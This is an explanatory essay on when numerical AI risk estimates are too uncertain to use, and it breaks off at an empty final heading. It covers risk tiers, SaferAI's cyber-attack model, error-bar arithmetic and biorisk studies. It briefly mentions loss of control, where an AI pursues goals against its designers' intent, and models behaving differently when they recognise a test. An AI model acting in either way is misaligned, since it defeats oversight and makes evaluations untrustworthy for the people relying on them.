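# When numerical risk estimates for AI harms are too uncertain to use, and how scenarios and risk sources can replace them

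## What is a risk estimate, and who proposed replacing it when it is too uncertain?

A risk estimate states, in numbers or in words, how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power stations have used numerical estimates for decades, and banks and insurers depend on them. Researchers are now trying to produce similar estimates for advanced AI systems, meaning general-purpose models that can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer. For some harms, such as criminal break-ins to company networks, researchers have a record of past losses to start from. For others, such as an AI system escaping its developers' control, hardly any record exists, and an estimate that reflects this uncertainty may range from trivial to catastrophic. In *Risk Tiers*, a memo on a meeting of experts convened by an Oxford research institute,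 Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) proposed that when the range is too wide, risk managers should work through scenarios or the sources of the risk instead of relying on the number, and still state openly how high the risk is.

### Risk sources, scenarios and harms

AI risk modellers borrowed their basic definition of risk from nuclear safety. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) wrote that a risk analysis answers what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen.

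They also distinguished a danger from the risk it creates. The ocean, for instance, is dangerous whether or not anyone is on it, but crossing it is much riskier in a rowboat than on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*, because the ship is a safeguard. The ocean would now be called a risk source. A scenario is an ordered chain of events that leads from the source to some damage. For example, a rower sets out, the wind gets up, a wave swamps the boat, and no other vessel is near. The harm is the damage, in this case a drowning.

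The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a risk source as anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with other things. It reserves "hazard" for sources that are inherently harmful, such as high voltage or a pathogen. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that many risk sources are not hazards, such as poor data or confusion over who has the authority to decide. Many writers on AI use "hazard" for both kinds of source.

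Ziosi and colleagues also give an AI example, in which a criminal group with moderate resources wants to extort money from small firms. The group uses an AI model to collect employees' email addresses, write malware that locks a firm's files, and compose messages that trick someone into opening the malware. The risk source is the model's ability to generate working code and plausible text. The scenario is the whole sequence from the group's decision to attack to the locked files, including every point where a spam filter or a good backup might have stopped it. The harm is the money the firms lose.

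In this example the source is a capability, something the model can do. A source can also be a propensity, something the model tends to do unprompted, such as stating falsehoods with confidence. Affordances are a third kind of source. They are the tools, access and setting that determine what the model can do in practice, such as an internet connection. None of these harms anyone until a chain of events connects it to a victim, which is why Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, call capabilities "sources of risks, not risks themselves".

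### Likelihood, severity and error bars

Kaplan and Garrick turned their three questions into a table. Each line holds a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and its consequence $x_i$, and the risk is the complete set of lines:

$$R = \{\langle s_i, p_i, x_i \rangle\}, \quad i = 1, \dots, N$$

Applied to the extortion example, with figures invented purely for illustration and scenarios that exclude one another, the table might look like this.

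| What happens in one year | Probability | Loss | Probability of at least this loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered attacks on individual firms | 0.50 | $10 million | 0.61 |
| A wave of attacks on one industry | 0.10 | $100 million | 0.11 |
| An attack through software that most small firms share | 0.01 | $1 billion | 0.01 |

The last column adds up the probabilities from the bottom. Plotted against the losses, it gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve.

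Multiplying each probability by its loss and adding the results gives $25 million a year here. Kaplan and Garrick thought the popular formula "risk is probability times consequence" misleading. The table shows why, since the second and third lines each contribute $10 million to the total, though one describes a bad year for a single industry and the other a national emergency. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence, and to keep the whole curve.

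They then accounted for uncertainty in the probabilities themselves, because the analyst does not really know that the third scenario has a probability of 0.01. If the year could be repeated thousands of times, the shared software would fail in some fraction of the repetitions. That fraction is a frequency, a fact about the world. The analyst can only have beliefs about it, and can express those beliefs as a probability distribution over possible frequencies. The single risk curve becomes a family of curves, one for each level of confidence. On the 90% curve, for example, the analyst is 90% confident that losses of a given size occur no more often than the curve indicates.

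Error bars summarize this by marking the range in which, according to the analyst, the true value lies with a stated probability, such as 90%. Suppose the bars on the third scenario run from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 10. Its contribution to the average yearly loss could then be anywhere from $500,000 to $100 million, so the single figure of $10 million means little.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge rather than from chance. No amount of study lets anyone predict the next toss of a fair coin, but someone who is unsure whether a coin is fair can find out by tossing it many times. Touzet and colleagues hold that the uncertainty about advanced AI is largely epistemic. More knowledge could therefore reduce it, but they expect it to persist for as long as developers build models the way they do now.

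### Thresholds, tiers and kinds of estimate

A risk estimate becomes useful when someone compares it with a risk threshold, the level of risk above which a system may not go ahead without further measures. Ziosi and colleagues quote thresholds from two other industries. In American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The two nuclear limits differ by a factor of a hundred, so an estimate whose error bars span a factor of a thousand cannot show whether a plant's risk is above or below the range between them.

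Risk tiers are ordered classes of risk that extend the idea from one limit to several. For each tier, the developer commits in advance to particular measures, from filtering a model's answers up to halting development.

Risk estimates come in three forms. A quantitative estimate gives measured or calculated numbers for likelihood and severity, such as a 1% chance per year of losing a billion dollars. A qualitative estimate uses descriptive categories, such as "unlikely" and "severe". In a semi-quantitative estimate, the assessor makes a qualitative judgement and then gives it a numerical score. Touzet and colleagues cite the UK's National Risk Register, in which the government places threats as different as pandemics and cyber attacks on a single grid of likelihood and impact.

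### The Oxford memo

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, brought together people from government, industry, academia and civil society to lay the groundwork for a "gold standard" for AI risk tiers. The resulting memo, *Risk Tiers*, was published on 16 June 2025 with fifteen authors. It records expert judgement and contains no experiment, so its credibility depends on its arguments.

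Those arguments come from dissatisfaction with current practice. AI companies mostly set their limits by capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a dangerous task. Caputo and colleagues grant that these tests are fairly simple to run and avoid the uncertainty of estimating real-world harm. But a test can miss a model whose abilities are uneven, and it does not show how much damage would follow if the safeguards failed. It also gives only a lower bound on the model's abilities, since a better prompt or tool may draw out more later.

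They therefore want tiers to be based on estimated harm, expressed in numbers wherever possible. The public can learn from a numerical estimate what a system might do to them, whereas a capability test shows only that an ability exists. Estimates also make it possible to see whether a safeguard lowers the likelihood of a harm or its severity. A developer could run a risk budget and choose the cheapest set of measures that brings a system into an acceptable tier. In their illustration, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, but raising those chances to 95% and 5% might make both unacceptable. The illustration keeps likelihood and severity separate, although they describe tiers as categories of "expected harm", which sounds like multiplying the two, as Kaplan and Garrick warned against.

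Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, add that numerical predictions are easier to check against events than verbal ones. If a modeller predicts a tenfold rise in damage and next year's losses stay flat, the model clearly needs revising, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is hard to refute. Campos, Murray and Papadatos signed both this paper and the memo, so the paper is not independent support for the memo. Touzet and colleagues, who include the same three, caution that people tend to give numbers too much weight, especially when they look precise.

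Risk managers should therefore estimate likelihood and severity in numbers when a risk can be analyzed quantitatively. If the nature of the risk makes measurement impossible, they should build tiers from a core set of representative scenarios. If that is also impossible, they should fall back on tiers defined by capability, as most companies already do.

Caputo and colleagues use cyber attacks as their model example of a risk that can be estimated numerically. Security specialists have measured and managed these risks for years, so there is a baseline for judging what AI adds. Victims already report incidents through existing channels, which supplies new data. Caputo and colleagues also expect small harms to arrive before large ones, because attackers will exploit easy flaws in weak systems before harder flaws in well-defended ones. A large jump in ability between two AI models could upset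 that forecast. There is also less data than Caputo and colleagues suggest. Murray and colleagues, who developed their method on cyber risk, concede that few realised harms can be linked directly to AI, which makes any risk model hard to validate.

Loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals or takes actions against the intent of its designers or users, is harder to estimate. Its outcomes vary so much that Caputo and colleagues see no good way to estimate severity at present, which makes the consequence column of Kaplan and Garrick's table hard to fill in. Ziosi and colleagues point to the lack of relevant historical data, which leaves the probability column in doubt too. Yet the memo describes this as a gap in current science and calls for research to close it, and Murray and colleagues intend their numerical method to cover loss of control eventually.

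Caputo and colleagues go further on harms to the information environment and to fundamental rights, which they say "seem inherently qualitative". They offer little argument for this, but one possible reason is that the loss of public trust or of a fair trial has no agreed unit of measurement, unlike deaths or financial losses. People also disagree about what counts as damage.

Lawyers have had a version of this dispute over the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI systems. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and this includes harm to fundamental rights. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, acknowledge the objection that measuring the value of a right is a contradiction, but they think quantification is compatible with rights. They read the law as already weighing harm to rights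 against a system's purpose. For example, it bans software that infers employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. They think quantification could be part of that weighing, with severity considered first, but they warn that companies left to choose their own method could engineer a low score.

"Inherently" is therefore too strong, though this does not mean that usable numbers are available. Ziosi and colleagues observe that discrimination and human-rights harms are difficult to capture even with qualitative approaches. Murray and colleagues include harmful manipulation among the risks they hope to quantify, but make no such claim for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects over time. Risks to the information environment probably fall into both groups, since a single campaign to sway an election resembles harmful manipulation and a slow decline in public trust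 resembles a diffuse risk.

### What the memo leaves open

Caputo and colleagues write that criteria for choosing between quantitative and qualitative methods would help risk managers, but they do not supply any. They also give two different conditions for switching to qualitative methods. In the summary, managers should switch when a number has "unacceptably large error bars". In the body, they should switch when the nature of the risk makes measurement impossible. These conditions differ because error bars can shrink as evidence comes in, while the nature of a risk does not change. Loss-of-control severity, which Caputo and colleagues hope to quantify one day, meets the first condition but arguably not the second.

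Kaplan and Garrick would have opposed the switch. They told people who said they lacked the data for probabilities that in such a case "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". An analyst who follows them always gives a numerical estimate, with a wider range when the uncertainty is greater. The disagreement is therefore about whether a very wide range still helps anyone decide which tier a system belongs in, and the memo contains no test for that. Ten months later, Ziosi and colleagues, including three of the memo's authors, still listed as an open problem how to make decisions about AI when uncertainty is high and many impacts are hard to quantify.

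The summary recommends "scenario- or source-based modeling" to replace an unusable number. The body describes scenario-based and capability-based tiers but never defines "source-based". The most natural reading is that a capability is one kind of risk source, which makes capability-based tiers one form of the source-based approach. This interpretation fits the ISO definition and the paper's phrase "model characteristics and other risk sources".

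On that reading, source-based modelling is the broader practice. An assessor would examine propensities, affordances and the setting of use alongside capabilities, and trace what each could lead to, which would address some of the memo's criticisms of capability tests. The summary and the body would still differ, because a developer following the summary could go straight from an unusable number to examining risk sources, while one following the body would first have to establish that no scenario-based tiers were possible.

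## Why are estimates of AI harms so uncertain?

Most numerical estimates of harm from AI are products of several smaller estimates, each uncertain. The width of the final range depends on how uncertain the parts are and how their errors combine. SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, has published one of the few estimates detailed enough to trace from beginning to end. The paper by Murray and colleagues that argues for numerical predictions describes SaferAI's method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) then applied it to cyber attacks.

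### How SaferAI builds an estimate

The method has six steps. First, the modellers divide a field of risk into scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. They discard combinations that are unrealistic or nearly identical, and favour those that have happened often and in which AI would make a difference. For cyber attacks, they chose nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a powerful state that steals secrets from government networks. In one, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into firms with yearly revenues of $10 million to $50 million, copies their data, encrypts their files and demands a ransom.

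Second, they break each scenario into parameters, which are numbers that someone can estimate separately. There are four: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. An attempt succeeds only if the attacker completes every necessary step, such as getting into the network, running malicious code there and encrypting the files. The modellers take these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. If $p_i$ is the probability of completing step $i$ after completing the one before it, then

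$$\text{expected yearly damage} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts} \times (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n) \times \text{damage per success}$$

Third, they estimate a baseline, the damage that attackers would do without AI, from government reports, security companies' surveys and past cases. In the ransomware scenario they assume ten groups, each making 200 attempts a year. A group has a 60% chance of getting into the network, a 50% chance of running its code there and a 70% chance of gaining an administrator's rights. After the remaining steps, 6.4% of attempts succeed completely. Each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, most of it in recovery work and lost business. In millions of dollars a year, the baseline is

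$$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times 0.8 \approx 102$$

Fourth, the modellers choose indicators, meaning measurable signs of what an AI model can do. They looked at two dozen benchmarks, or standardized tests, and kept Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

Fifth, they turn test results into changes in the parameters. No data connects the two, so they ask experts what each parameter would become if attackers had an AI model that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. The improvement over the baseline is called the uplift. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss one another's answers and estimate again. This process, called expert elicitation, is slow. The ransomware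 scenario has ten parameters and five levels of difficulty for each, so each expert makes about 50 estimates per round. The modellers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who accepted covered only this scenario.

For the other eight, the modellers relied on simulated experts. They had Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five professional roles, such as malware analyst and network defender, and asked each the same kind of questions. One human specialist then checked the answers for implausible values. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that such panels are attractive because they are cheap and fast enough to supply thousands of estimates, and because other people can rerun them.

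The sixth step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which uses random sampling to estimate how uncertain inputs affect the result. The modellers fit a probability distribution to every answer. A computer then picks one expert, draws a value for each parameter from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many thousands of times, and the spread of the results gives the error bars.

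### What the cyber models found

Murray and colleagues estimated the damage at two levels of AI ability: that of the best models in October 2025, and that of a hypothetical model able to solve every task in both benchmarks. At the 2025 level, expected damage rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most in the amateur invoice fraud scenario, because language models can already write convincing personal emails. The hypothetical model raised expected damage further. The parameter that contributed most to the increase varied by scenario. In some, AI mainly added attackers, and in others it made attacks more likely to succeed or more costly.

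In the remaining two scenarios, espionage by a state and ransomware against large firms, the 2025 models appeared to *reduce* the damage. The simulated experts attributed this to current AI tools misleading skilled attackers and slowing them down. The modellers found that the reduction was also partly an artefact of how the simulated experts expressed their uncertainty. The baseline ranges were lopsided, with a small chance of very large values that pulled the average up. The simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowered the average even for parameters where they expected almost no change.

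Murray and colleagues advise against using any of these numbers to make decisions yet. They published the numbers so that specialists could identify which ones they dispute.

### How wide the error bars are

Murray and colleagues ran a simulation for the small-firm ransomware scenario, using answers from simulated experts. The main 90% ranges it produced for attackers using the best AI of October 2025 are below.

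| Parameter | Low end | Most likely | High end | High end divided by low end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 3.7 | 12 | 58 | 16 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 18% | 66% | 93% | 5.3 |
| Chance of running malicious code | 10% | 61% | 92% | 9.3 |
| Chance of gaining an administrator's rights | 18% | 76% | 95% | 5.2 |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 45% | 70% | 86% | 1.9 |
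| Victim's recovery cost | $0.28 million | $0.70 million | $1.84 million | 6.6 |

The number of groups has the widest range, and the human experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. Their disagreement over quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of criminals has no such limit. However, the modellers found that each of the four main parameters added a similar amount of uncertainty to the total, so better data on any one of them would still leave most of the uncertainty in place.

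The study's charts understate the uncertainty. Their error bars cover only the middle 50% of outcomes. They also show the damage with AI divided by a single average for the baseline, which leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline.

Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied together. If one estimate is 70% lower than another on both the number of attackers and the number of attempts, the total is lower by a factor of about eleven, because 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09. For the scenario as a whole, the human experts expected much larger increases in damage, in places more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did.

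The two distributions also differed in shape. A few extreme outcomes pulled the human experts' average above the entire middle half of their outcomes. These extremes became more prominent as the AI became more capable, which is reasonable, since nobody has yet seen criminals use such a model. The simulated experts' answers showed no such pattern.

The simulated panel's closer agreement does not show better knowledge, because one language model played all five roles and the modellers suspect that the roles were too similar. The panel also sometimes predicted *less* uplift from a model that could solve harder tasks, even though that model could also solve all the easier ones. Eight of the nine scenarios depend on this panel alone, so their published ranges are probably too narrow.

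Human experts have difficulty judging their own uncertainty too. Someone whose best guess is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range. Murray and colleagues checked whether the nine experts did this by correlating each expert's distance from the group average with the width of their range. The correlations ran from 0.08, which is almost no relationship, to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. Some experts gave narrow ranges even though their estimates were far from their colleagues'. One gave a value three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

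### How uncertainty multiplies

Moderate uncertainty about each part of an estimate can produce extreme uncertainty about the whole. Suppose an estimate multiplies five factors, and the top of each factor's 90% range is ten times the bottom. Suppose also that each factor is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve, so a value three times too high is as likely as one three times too low.

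If the errors in the five factors are independent, some factors will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. Each factor's range is one power of ten wide. Independent widths combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the product's range is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24, powers of ten wide. If the errors are fully correlated, all five factors are too high or too low together, and the widths add up to five powers of ten.

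$$\text{independent: } 10^{\sqrt{5}} \approx 172 \qquad\qquad \text{fully correlated: } 10^{5} = 100{,}000$$

Real cases lie between these. If every pair of factors has the correlation $\rho$ (measured on the logarithms), the top of the range is $10^{\sqrt{5(1+4\rho)}}$ times the bottom. This ratio is 1,000 for a weak correlation of 0.2 and about 7,500 for a correlation of 0.5. Factors that offset each other would narrow the range. For example, some of SaferAI's experts thought that groups that attacked more often would also attract more police attention.

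The average is even more fragile than the range. In the independent case, it is higher than about 78% of possible outcomes, which puts it above the middle half, as the average was for SaferAI's human experts. With full correlation, it is about 460 times the median and lies above the 90% range. In that case, roughly 97% of the expected damage comes from the worst 5% of outcomes, which experts know least about.

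If we treat the six ranges in the table as independent and approximately lognormal, the same calculation gives a rough combined range for the ransomware scenario, with the top about 100 times the bottom. This estimate leaves out the number of attempts and uses the simulated experts' ranges.

The errors are probably not independent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report that draws on a workshop with 22 specialists, points out that an AI model's abilities tend to rise together. A model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it from security software, so an expert who underestimates the first ability is likely to underestimate the second. Several of the report's authors, including Malcolm Murray, work at SaferAI, so some of this criticism comes from the people who developed the method.

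SaferAI's simulation captures some of the dependence between estimates. Experts estimate each step assuming the attacker has completed the one before. Each run also takes all its values from one expert, so an expert's tendency to expect high uplift affects the whole run. But for a given expert and level of AI ability, the simulation draws each parameter independently.

Modelling the correlations directly is difficult because each pair of parameters needs its own estimate, and five parameters form 10 pairs while ten form 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that these extra guesses could add more uncertainty than they remove. For a similar reason, many of the workshop's participants doubted that breaking scenarios into finer steps would help. Every new step needs a number, and where data is poor the total can depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can check, even though the more detailed model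 looks more precise.

### Why the inputs are uncertain

The record of cyber crime is long but incomplete. Criminals rarely publicise failed attacks, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Surveys also give conflicting figures. SaferAI's modellers found that recent figures from different security companies for the average ransom ranged from about $0.55 million to $2.73 million. Two sources indicated that around 30% of victims pay, while a third reported that 56% had paid and recovered their data. Such differences can come from the wording of the question. The third source, for example, may have asked firms about their worst incident.

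An insurer can check a flood-risk model against past floods, but there have been no AI-enabled catastrophes to check a model of AI risk against. Jackson and colleagues point out that showing whether such a model is right would require the outcomes it is meant to prevent. Modellers can still vary the inputs to see how much their conclusions depend on each assumption, but this doesn't show whether the assumptions are true.

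The baseline is also becoming harder to find. SaferAI's modellers relied largely on figures from the two or three years before their study, when few attackers used AI. Jackson and colleagues expect data on unaided attacks to become scarcer as criminals build AI into their work in ways outsiders cannot see. Older data is a poor substitute because crime changes quickly. Criminals who used LockBit, a ransomware service that police disrupted in February 2024, received an average of about $30,000 per payment that year and about $5,000 the next.

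A baseline can also be zero. If amateurs have never sabotaged a uranium-processing plant, the number of attackers without AI is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. Someone then has to estimate the number of future attacks directly, with no past attacks to start from. This is a serious limitation because entirely new attacks are among the things people fear most from AI.

Benchmark scores are also only loosely connected to real attacks, as the modellers' handling of BountyBench shows. The best published result they knew of came from an OpenAI coding agent that had found five of the benchmark's 47 flaws. In the modellers' ranking from easiest to hardest, these five were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. The modellers added these ranks to get 113. Because the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, they treated the agent as able to find the 14 easiest flaws, although it had found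 only two of those and three much harder ones. They call the procedure imperfect and note that the published results were out of date, so they probably underestimated the best AI of the time.

Other links between benchmarks and harm are even weaker. The modellers used Cybench to estimate how AI would change the size of ransom payments. They chose it because it includes cryptography puzzles, and stronger encryption might give the criminals more leverage. They concede that ransom size probably has little to do with Cybench or their other benchmark. Their human experts disagreed strongly about whether a model that excels at programming would also be better at pressing a victim to pay.

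Jackson and colleagues add that models may behave differently when they recognize a test, and that developers may tailor models to well-known benchmarks. They think expert judgement is increasingly used partly to make up for these weaknesses. Experts can consider things that a benchmark misses, but the benchmark's uncertainty carries over into their answers. When language models replace the experts, the assessment is also circular, because the tool estimating the danger is the same kind of system as the one being assessed.

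Attackers and defenders also respond to each other, while most risk models describe a single moment. SaferAI held defences constant because it expects attackers to adopt AI sooner than defenders. It also assumed that no safeguards limit attackers' access to an AI model's dangerous abilities. Both assumptions raise the estimates. Other reactions could raise or lower them. If AI makes an attack more profitable, more criminals may attempt it, in addition to each attack doing more damage. If losses become severe enough, firms may pay for better protection. A model can include such reactions, but each one adds parameters to estimate.

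Finally, no set of scenarios is complete. Nine types of attack do not cover all cyber crime, and the modellers often narrowed their scenarios further to make them easier to estimate. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may in effect give a lower bound on the total risk. The gap between the estimated and total risk is probably larger for loss of control, which has no agreed catalogue of steps like the one for hacking.

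A true lower bound would still be useful because it could show that a risk is too high, though not that it is acceptable. SaferAI's total may not be a lower bound. The missing scenarios make it too low, but assuming fixed defences and unrestricted access may make the estimate for each scenario too high, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

### Measurements and forecasts in biology

Experiments can replace some of this guesswork. Jackson and colleagues suggest that, once criminals routinely use AI, researchers may be able to measure its contribution only in studies with recruited participants. In a trial of this kind published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt biological laboratory work, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some without.

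On the main outcome, 5.2% of the participants with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people against five, and one more success in the AI group would have almost erased the difference. For individual tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have reduced the novices' chances of succeeding at a task by about a quarter, or more than doubled them.

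This range is narrow for an AI risk estimate, since its top is only 3.5 times its bottom, but it widens quickly when a project requires several tasks in a row. If there are five tasks and the uplift is the same for each, the combined uplift is $1.4^5$, or about 5.4, with a range from $0.74^5 \approx 0.2$ to $2.62^5 \approx 123$. The errors are fully correlated because one unknown number applies to all five tasks. The top figure is possible only if novices without AI succeed at each task less than about 38% of the time, since otherwise AI would raise the probability above 1. Subject to that limit, the results of a trial with 153 participants are consistent with both a large reduction in risk and a hundredfold increase.

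Estimates of a complete biological attack still depend on judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that AI models acquire several abilities, including matching a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

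These two figures are less precise than they look, because a median doesn't show how far apart the individual estimates are. The severity is open-ended too, since an epidemic that killed 50 million people would count the same as one that killed just over 100,000. Multiplying the probabilities by 100,000 deaths therefore gives only a minimum expected toll, which rises from 300 to 1,500 deaths a year. The fivefold increase also depends on how much a model that succeeds in tests would help someone carry out an attack. Hong and colleagues measured a small part of that effect for mid-2025 models and could not establish whether the help made novices more or less likely to succeed.

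## When is an estimate too uncertain to use?

There appears to be no agreed cut-off for when an AI risk estimate is too uncertain to use. Caputo and colleagues wrote of "unacceptably large error bars" without saying how large is unacceptable. More than a year later, specialists at a workshop that Jackson and colleagues reported on had still not agreed on how to validate AI risk models. A cut-off based only on the width of the error bars would not work, because the acceptable width depends on the decision being made.

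A risk manager can instead apply several tests to an estimate, though none were originally rules for AI. Statisticians, climate scientists, and analysts of oil platforms and particle colliders have published some of these tests. Others are arithmetic that anyone can check.

### Ranges and thresholds

Suppose a regulator refuses any AI system whose chance of causing a particular disaster is above 1 in 10,000 a year. Three developers submit estimates, each with 90% error bars.

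| Developer | Low end | High end | High end divided by low end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | Below the threshold |
| B | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 | Undecided |
| C | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | Undecided |

Developer A's range is 25 times as wide as B's, but only A can go ahead based on its estimate, because even the high end of its range is a tenth of the threshold. This test follows from the purpose of a threshold and does not depend on any published rule.

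The risks from B and C could each be above or below the threshold. Safeguards that halve B's risk would bring the high end of its range down to the threshold, but C's risk would have to fall a hundredfold. When a narrow range includes the threshold, reducing the risk may be easier than measuring it more precisely.

An assessor can also calculate the probability that the true risk is above the threshold. If the three estimates are lognormal, this probability is about 1 in 2,000 for A and 50% for both B and C, whose medians lie on the threshold. A regulator therefore cannot use it to distinguish B from C either, and would also need to know how far above the threshold the risk might be.

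Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on the workshop report, want risk models to report the probability that a threshold has been crossed. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, they propose calculating it with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the ones it influences. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. When there is new evidence about one variable, a computer updates the probabilities of the others.

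A toy version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI model writes phishing emails as well as an expert does, and a separate 40% chance that spam filters have fallen behind. If both are true, the chance that the threshold has been crossed is 50%. If only one is true it is 10%, and if neither is true it is 1%. The overall probability is

$$0.12 \times 0.5 + 0.18 \times 0.1 + 0.28 \times 0.1 + 0.42 \times 0.01 \approx 0.11$$

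If a test then shows that the model writes at expert level, the probability rises to 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 26%. An assessor can also run the network backwards by assuming that the threshold has been crossed and finding which variable is the most likely cause.

The answer still depends on the tables, and Jackson and colleagues accept that there may not be enough data to fill in a complex network well enough to draw conclusions about thresholds. They also regard choosing an intolerable level of risk as a social question rather than a statistical one. The same is surely true of choosing what probability of crossing the threshold to accept. Finally, the calculation needs a numerical threshold, and the cyber thresholds that companies have published are generally not numerical.

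Caputo and colleagues suggest protecting borderline decisions with safety margins, which they call safety buffers. The margin should grow with the measurement error and be larger in higher risk tiers. They give no formula, but the error factor, which is the 95th percentile of an estimate divided by its median, can supply one. To be 95% confident that a risk is below a threshold, a developer needs a median estimate no higher than the threshold divided by the error factor. For a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the median can be at most 1 in 20,000 if the error factor is 2, and 1 in a million if it is 100.

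A regulator could require 99% confidence for the most serious harms. For a lognormal estimate, those limits would then tighten to about 1 in 27,000 and 1 in 6.7 million. Developers with poor measurements would face much stricter limits, which would give them a reason to measure better, but also a reason to report error bars that are too narrow. Someone other than the developer would therefore have to check the error bars.

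### When the tail decides the answer

A median below the threshold can be misleading. Calculating the expected harm requires the mean, and so does giving a single probability for next year, which is an average over all the frequencies the analyst considers possible. When the range is very wide, a few extreme possibilities can largely determine the mean, as with the five multiplied factors in the previous section.

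The effect is easy to calculate for a lognormal estimate. Write the unknown yearly probability as $X = e^{\mu + \sigma Z}$, where $Z$ follows the standard bell curve. The median is then $e^{\mu}$, the mean is $e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}$ and the 95th percentile is $e^{\mu + 1.645\sigma}$. The error factor $F$ is therefore $e^{1.645\sigma}$, which gives

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln F}{1.645} \qquad\qquad \frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = e^{\sigma^2/2} = \exp\left[\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\ln F}{1.645}\right)^2\right]$$

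| Error factor | Mean divided by median | Share of the mean that comes from the top 5% of values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 16% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 100 | 50 | 88% |
| 224 | 224 | 95% |
| 1,000 | about 6,750 | 99.5% |

The mean reaches the 95th percentile when $\sigma^2/2 = 1.645\sigma$, which gives $\sigma = 3.29$ and an error factor of about 224. Beyond that point, the mean lies outside the 90% error bars. In SaferAI's small-firm ransomware scenario, the top of the rough combined range is about 100 times the bottom, so the error factor is about 10, well below 224. Multiplying five factors that each span one power of ten gives an error factor of about 13 if their errors are independent, but about 316 if they are fully correlated.

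When error bars are this wide, the shape of the curve matters as much as the evidence. Suppose an estimate has a median of 1 in a million a year and an error factor of 1,000, so its error bars run from 1 in a billion to 1 in 1,000. If the curve is lognormal, the mean is about 1 in 150. Part of that curve lies above a probability of 1, which is impossible, and counting those values as exactly 1 lowers the mean to about 1 in 580. A curve that spreads the belief evenly over the powers of ten and then stops can have the same median and error bars, but its mean is about 1 in 7,100.

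All three curves fit everything the experts said, but their means differ by a factor of nearly 50. The median is one hundredth of the regulator's threshold of 1 in 10,000. The lognormal curve's mean is 68 times the threshold, while the even curve's mean is only just above it. No expert has data on the top 5% of possibilities to show which curve is right. An analyst can detect this problem by calculating the mean with two or three reasonable curves and one or two caps. If the decision changes with the choice of curve or cap, the estimate is too uncertain for a decision about expected harm.

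An error factor of 224 is a useful warning sign but not a natural boundary, since the top 5% of values already supply most of the mean at an error factor of 100. When an estimate fails this test, the tail still matters, because most of the danger may lie there. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, encourages its report authors to describe the tails of important variables, with numbers if possible and in words if not (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*). A risk manager could likewise describe the extreme outcomes separately instead of averaging them into a single figure.

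### What a clean record can show

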